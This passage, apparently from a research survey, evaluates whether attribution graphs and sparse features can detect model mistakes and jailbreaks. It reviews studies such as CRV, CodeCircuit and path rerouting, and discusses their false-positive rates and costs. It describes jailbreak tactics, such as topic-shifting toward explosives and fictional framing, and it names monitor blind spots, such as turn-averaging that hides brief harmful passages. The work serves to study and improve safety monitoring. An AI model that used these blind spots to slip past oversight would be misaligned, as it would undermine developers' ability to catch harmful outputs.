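The researchers ran Qwen2.5 7B over the text of a real 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with other models. The original model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers traced back from the nonsense through Qwen2.5's activations and found a feature for jailbreak prompts that try to override safety rules. This feature was linked to earlier features for nuclear weapons, domination and safety disclaimers.

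The same method found no feature specifically for adversarial prompts when used with an SAE trained on single tokens. The graph led instead to features for things such as chemical names and JSON, a data format. An attack spread over a whole turn may therefore be easier to label from the average across its tokens than from any one token.

This evidence comes from a single conversation, and the researchers assembled the readable part of its graph by hand. They traced only the nonsense at the end, using Qwen2.5 instead of the model that wrote it, so the graph doesn't explain why that model began to comply. It also doesn't show that the adversarial-prompt feature stays inactive in harmless conversations, as it would need to for use in a monitor.

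In a broader test, Der and colleagues changed features in 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The direction of the effect almost always matched. Its size matched less well in longer conversations, and turn-averaged features did worse than per-token ones. The poorer match in longer conversations doesn't show that the warning signal itself weakens. A developer could test whether it does, with much less work, by recording the feature's value at every turn of many attacks and harmless conversations.

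Averaging would also hide a short harmful passage in a long turn, much as it did for Google DeepMind's simplest probe. In another test, a language model had to match a list of active features to the correct one of ten texts. It succeeded 95% of the time with the strongest per-token features and 74% of the time with turn-averaged ones. A monitor might therefore use turn averages to detect a sustained attack, but it would need to score individual tokens to catch a brief one.

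## Attribution graphs as detectors

Researchers used the attribution graphs described so far to explain outputs they had already singled out, but a detector has to determine whether something is wrong with an ordinary output. Since 2025, a few teams have tried to use graphs as detectors, mostly to catch mistakes in arithmetic and code. There is less work on harmful content, and none of it comes close to a working monitor.

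### Turning a graph into a row of numbers

Graphs vary in size, but a classifier needs the same number of inputs every time. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, therefore reduce each graph to a fixed list of statistics. Their method, CRV, checks a model's written reasoning in four stages:

1. Split the reasoning into steps, such as "15 + 7 = 22".
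2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each step.
3. Prune the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and calculate the statistics.
4. Train a classifier on steps labelled correct or incorrect.

Some of the statistics are general, such as the number of features left after pruning and the model's confidence in the next token. Others describe the nodes, such as their average and highest activations, the influence of the error nodes, and the number of active features at each layer. A third group describes the graph's shape: how densely the nodes connect, whether a few hubs dominate, and how many steps separate the prompt from the output.

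*CodeCircuit* applies the same recipe to each line of a computer program. It adds a ratio that measures how much of the graph the features fail to explain:

η = total weight of edges leaving error nodes / total weight of edges leaving features

Both totals ignore signs. In the invented graph for the bleach question, the error node's edges have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the features' edges have weights of 1.8, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.3, so the ratio is 0.8/4.2, or about 0.19. The graph has 5 nodes and 6 of the 20 possible directed edges, so its density is 0.3. It has three features, and the highest activation is 3.

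A graph about baking bread would produce the same row of numbers as the graph about bleach if it had the same weights, so the classifier can learn something about how the model computed its answer but nothing directly about the subject. This works for detecting mistakes, because a miscalculation is a kind of malfunction, but a model may be working correctly when it writes accurate instructions for making a poison. A harm detector would probably have to track which features were active, which would make it very similar to an SAE probe.

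### Mistakes in arithmetic and code

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *CodeCircuit* tested its method on programs Gemma 2 2B wrote in three programming languages. In the table, the untrained methods are formulas based on measures such as the model's confidence or how its activations change between layers. The last column gives the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the mistakes.

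| Task | Graph classifier, AUROC | Best untrained method | Best trained probe | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | not tested | 78% |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | not tested | 80% |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | not tested | 81% |

The graph classifier won every comparison, and its arithmetic result is strong. But the probes did so badly that they may not have been a fair baseline. On two of CRV's three tasks, the linear probe worked best on the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before the first layer. The probe also averaged activations over each step, which can obscure a single wrong digit, although a last-token probe did slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues didn't try an attention probe, which had removed much of the apparent advantage of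 SAE features in earlier comparisons.

*CodeCircuit* did not include a trained probe in its comparison. Only its own classifier was trained on labelled bugs, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of graphs from the benefit of labels. GPT-4o produced the labels by judging each line. The two studies also share a lead author, so they aren't fully independent.

The false positive rates would make these detectors hard to use in practice. In one study, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. In 1,000 such steps, a threshold that catches 11 of the 12 mistakes would also flag about 366 of the 988 correct steps, so roughly 3% of the flags would be right. If false alarms were independent across steps, a correct four-step solution would have an 84% chance of at least one at that threshold. Neither study reports a detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or below.

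### How much of the signal comes from the graph

Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time on the arithmetic task to see which mattered. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the node statistics, to 0.896 without the general ones, and to 0.909 without those describing the graph's shape.

The shape of the graph therefore added the least, even though the connections between features distinguish a graph from a list of active features. Some of the other statistics, such as the model's confidence, don't require a graph. An obvious next step is to test a classifier that uses only information from a single forward pass through the transcoders. If it did nearly as well, most of the computation used to build graphs would be unnecessary.

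Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step they wanted to check. The AUROC on arithmetic was still 0.86, and on GSM8K the earlier graphs matched the later ones (both 0.70). Since the model hasn't made the mistake yet at that point, the graph may instead reflect a bad plan or just a hard next step. Either would be useful as a warning, but a classifier that detects difficulty will also flag hard steps that the model gets right.

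There is some evidence that the edited features have a causal effect on the model's output. In one example, Llama had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed a highly active multiplication feature. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model correctly added 7 first. This is one of only two worked examples, so it doesn't show how often the method finds a feature worth changing.

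Other graph statistics have produced weaker results. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used five of them to predict when Gemma 3 4B would hallucinate about an image. On 150 answers, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guesses in the same test. Paths through the graph averaged 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinations, and even the more informative statistics differed on average by only a few per cent.

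### New kinds of mistake

A monitor must handle cases unlike its training data, and graph classifiers transfer badly even between similar tasks. CRV's arithmetic classifier had an AUROC of 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best untrained method, and its logic classifier scored 0.44, worse than guessing. Training one classifier on all three tasks restored most of the performance, with scores of 0.65 on logic, 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K. One classifier can evidently learn several kinds of mistake if it is trained on examples of each.

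*CodeCircuit* describes its classifier's transfer between programming languages as robust, which seems overstated. The Python score fell from 0.80 to 0.55 when the classifier was trained on Java, and to 0.53 when it was trained on C++. Both scores still beat the paper's baseline for this comparison, the model's confidence in its next token. But on C++, the transferred classifiers scored 0.59 and 0.57, while the best untrained method scored 0.59. The Java and C++ tasks were translations of the Python ones, so this should have been a fairly easy test.

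The same weakness would be serious in a detector of harmful content. A graph classifier trained on instructions for weapons might be close to useless on fraud, or on weapons requests inside an unfamiliar jailbreak.

### Fifty-seven failures without clear types

Even if a graph can't reliably flag a failure, it might help someone work out what kind of failure it is. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for such types among 57 failures by Qwen3-0.6B in following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems. Instead of tracing one token, they traced the difference between two logits:

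Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

In one case, the model should have started its answer with double angle brackets but wrote "First", with a difference of 5.25. The researchers traced this difference back through the model's hidden states in a graph with one node for each token at each layer. Such graphs contain no sparse features, so they need no transcoder and can handle much longer prompts, but each node is harder to interpret.

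A heatmap of the input tokens was enough to explain 34 of the failures. For the remaining 23, the researchers built graphs and grouped them by how the difference grew from layer to layer. This gave three groups of 13, 7 and 3. They then grouped the same graphs by where the difference came from, such as the surrounding text or the marker at the start of the input. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, with a score of −0.004 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

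This doesn't contradict CRV, which separates failures from correct steps. All 57 cases in this study were failures, and it tested whether graphs separate one kind of failure from another. With only 23 graphs, it could also have missed real groups. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to sort flagged answers automatically by the structure of their graphs. Finding Δ also requires knowing both the wrong token and the right one. Tan and colleagues used four language models and human annotators to locate the wrong token. For the right token, they took the highest-ranked alternative that led a model back to a correct answer.

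### Circuits behind jailbreaks

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 2 7B Chat that make it answer jailbreaks with phrases of agreement (*Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, ICML 2025 workshop). The circuits they found consist of attention heads and MLP pathways, as in *JailbreakScope*. Disabling these circuits while the model chose its first token reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 80%.

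That is good evidence that the circuits help jailbreaks succeed. Despite the paper's title, disabling a circuit doesn't measure how well its activity would detect jailbreaks. A detector would have to read that activity without changing it. Harmless requests also lead to phrases of agreement, so a monitor that responded to the model agreeing to help would flag most of an assistant's ordinary work.

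In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), Wagle, Uddin and colleagues used sparse features on the same model. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless prompt and an attack. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks about cooking techniques, and the attack moves from cooking to chemistry to explosives. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

The researchers compared the two graphs in each pair in four ways. Three of the measures had no significant correlation with success: the overall difference between the graphs, the number of features that the attack weakened, and the number of new features. The fourth, path rerouting, takes the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and measures how much each one changes under attack:

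R = |A(attack) − A(harmless)| / A(harmless)

A is the product of the edge weights along the path. If A is 0.9 for the harmless prompt and 0.3 for the attack, R is about 0.67. The average R over the 20 paths correlated with attack success at 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72).

The pattern was cleaner among the 11 attacks that led from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The four successful attacks had values of 0.88 or more, and the seven failures had values of 0.67 or less. If rerouting had nothing to do with success, the four successes would rank in the top four only once in 330 cases. But the researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, and the original sorting had put one of the four successes in another category.

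There are other reasons to doubt the result:

- When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs from the first 6 layers to the first 16, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. The two versions of the measure were almost unrelated across the 30 pairs.
- They attribute the drop to poor transcoders at layer 3 and layers 5 to 10, counting from 0. But layers 3 and 5 were already in the original graphs, and their transcoders explained only 21% and 44% of the variance.
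- Two of the four successful answers opened like refusals, one of them with "As a responsible and ethical AI language". The researchers report that longer versions went on to give technical content.
- Switching off the three strongest new features in each successful attack never restored a refusal. These features made up only about 15% of the new activity, so the test was a weak one.

The study also has no pairs in which both prompts are harmless, so the false positive rate is unknown. A harmless change of subject, such as moving from cooking to chemistry to ask which pans react with tomatoes, might reroute just as many paths.

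### The missing harmless prompt

A live monitor receives only the user's prompt. To calculate path rerouting, it would also need a harmless prompt on a closely related topic. Writing a good one requires identifying and removing the harmful part of the request, and a system that could do this reliably would already have detected the harm.

The harmless prompt must be related to the harmful one. Wagle and colleagues tested another 500 pairs in which the prompts were unrelated, such as a question about Mongolian throat singing and a request about counterfeit money. Path rerouting was exactly zero for all 500, even though 42 of the attacks succeeded. The two graphs in each pair had almost no nodes in common, so there were no shared paths to compare. The measure of overall difference also failed, because it was close to its maximum for nearly every pair.

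A language model could write a harmless version of each prompt. But this would require calling a second model for every request, and that model could classify the request directly. The researchers suggest comparing each attack with a collection of harmless prompts, but they leave this to future work.

Developers also have limited need for a measure like path rerouting, because it predicts whether a known attack will succeed, and they can find that out by reading the model's answer.

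### Delay, cost and attention

CRV and *CodeCircuit* don't need a matched prompt, so in principle they could run on live traffic. However, Zhao and colleagues say CRV requires too much computation to be a practical verifier. Each graph can take from seconds to minutes to compute. CRV also works best after a step is complete, so the model would have to either wait after each step or show the user unchecked text.

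Wagle and colleagues' graphs were much quicker to compute, at under three seconds per pair. But they covered only the first six layers, used small transcoders and connected features only at the same token position. They therefore omit the information that attention carries from "cooking" to "explosives", which the attack depends on. Standard attribution graphs include edges between tokens, but they hold attention patterns fixed, which still leaves gaps, as it did for the weapon-name puzzle that jailbroke Claude 3.5 Haiku.

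A classifier can use attention patterns directly, without an attribution graph. *CodeTD* (2026) describes the shape of a code model's attention patterns using topology, the mathematics of how things connect, to detect faulty code. When a model wrote several programs for a task, picking the one with the best score improved the pass rate by up to 17.6%. This test also covered only mistakes, so it's unclear whether harmful answers produce distinctive attention patterns too.

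### Reviewing flagged answers

Graphs could have a more modest role at the end of a cascade, helping a person understand cases that less computationally intensive monitors had already flagged. Delay would matter much less there, but the amount of computation would still matter. By the earlier estimate, one graph with 7,500 targets takes as much arithmetic as 1,250 to 7,500 forward passes over the text, while reading and answering an exchange takes about one. If a company made a single graph for each of the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's cascade would have refused, the graphs would add an average of 0.6 to 3.8 forward passes per exchange across all traffic, increasing computation by 60% to 380%. CRV's limit of 4,096 features would roughly halve this increase, but a company could still practically make graphs for only a small sample of flagged cases.

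The closest test of this role is *ADAG* (2026), which analyses many variants of one jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. It traces each variant from the last token before the answer and groups the features automatically. The model refused more often when one group contributed more, and the attack succeeded more often when another did. Silencing a third group also prevented harmful answers, but that group seemed to control instruction-following in general, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for the cause of the jailbreak.

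This shows that graphs can help explain why some versions of an attack work better than others. It doesn't test whether a reviewer with a graph makes better or faster decisions than one who reads only the conversation. For most flagged exchanges, the text should be enough to decide whether the answer was harmful. A graph seems more useful when a developer wants to know why an attack worked and has many versions of it to compare.

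### Choosing features for a cheaper monitor

The other option is to build graphs once, in advance, and use them to choose which features a fast monitor should read. A graph might show, for example, that a general feature for harmful requests matters more than a feature for one chemical. The monitor could then load a few encoder rows without building any more graphs.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) comes closest to this idea, though it uses attention heads rather than attribution graphs. It identifies heads that keep responding to harmful content under jailbreaks, then uses them to detect harmful inputs without further training. In one example, a user invented a magical realm to obtain a copyrighted film script. The words of the actual request pushed the detector towards "harmful" in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, while the effect of the surrounding template varied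 by model.

This method is meant to avoid a problem with choosing features from attribution graphs. On a refused request, many of the most influential features may be refusal features, which a successful jailbreak can silence. Pruning the graph would also remove any feature that responds reliably to harmful requests but has little effect on the answer, even though such a feature would be ideal for a monitor.

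There seems to be no published test of a harm monitor whose features came from attribution graphs, though one wouldn't be difficult to run. A developer could choose 16 features by their influence in graphs and another 16 by the gap between their average values on harmful and harmless prompts, then train the same type of classifier on each set. The test would need to compare both classifiers with a plain probe trained on the same examples, using new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, at a low false positive rate.
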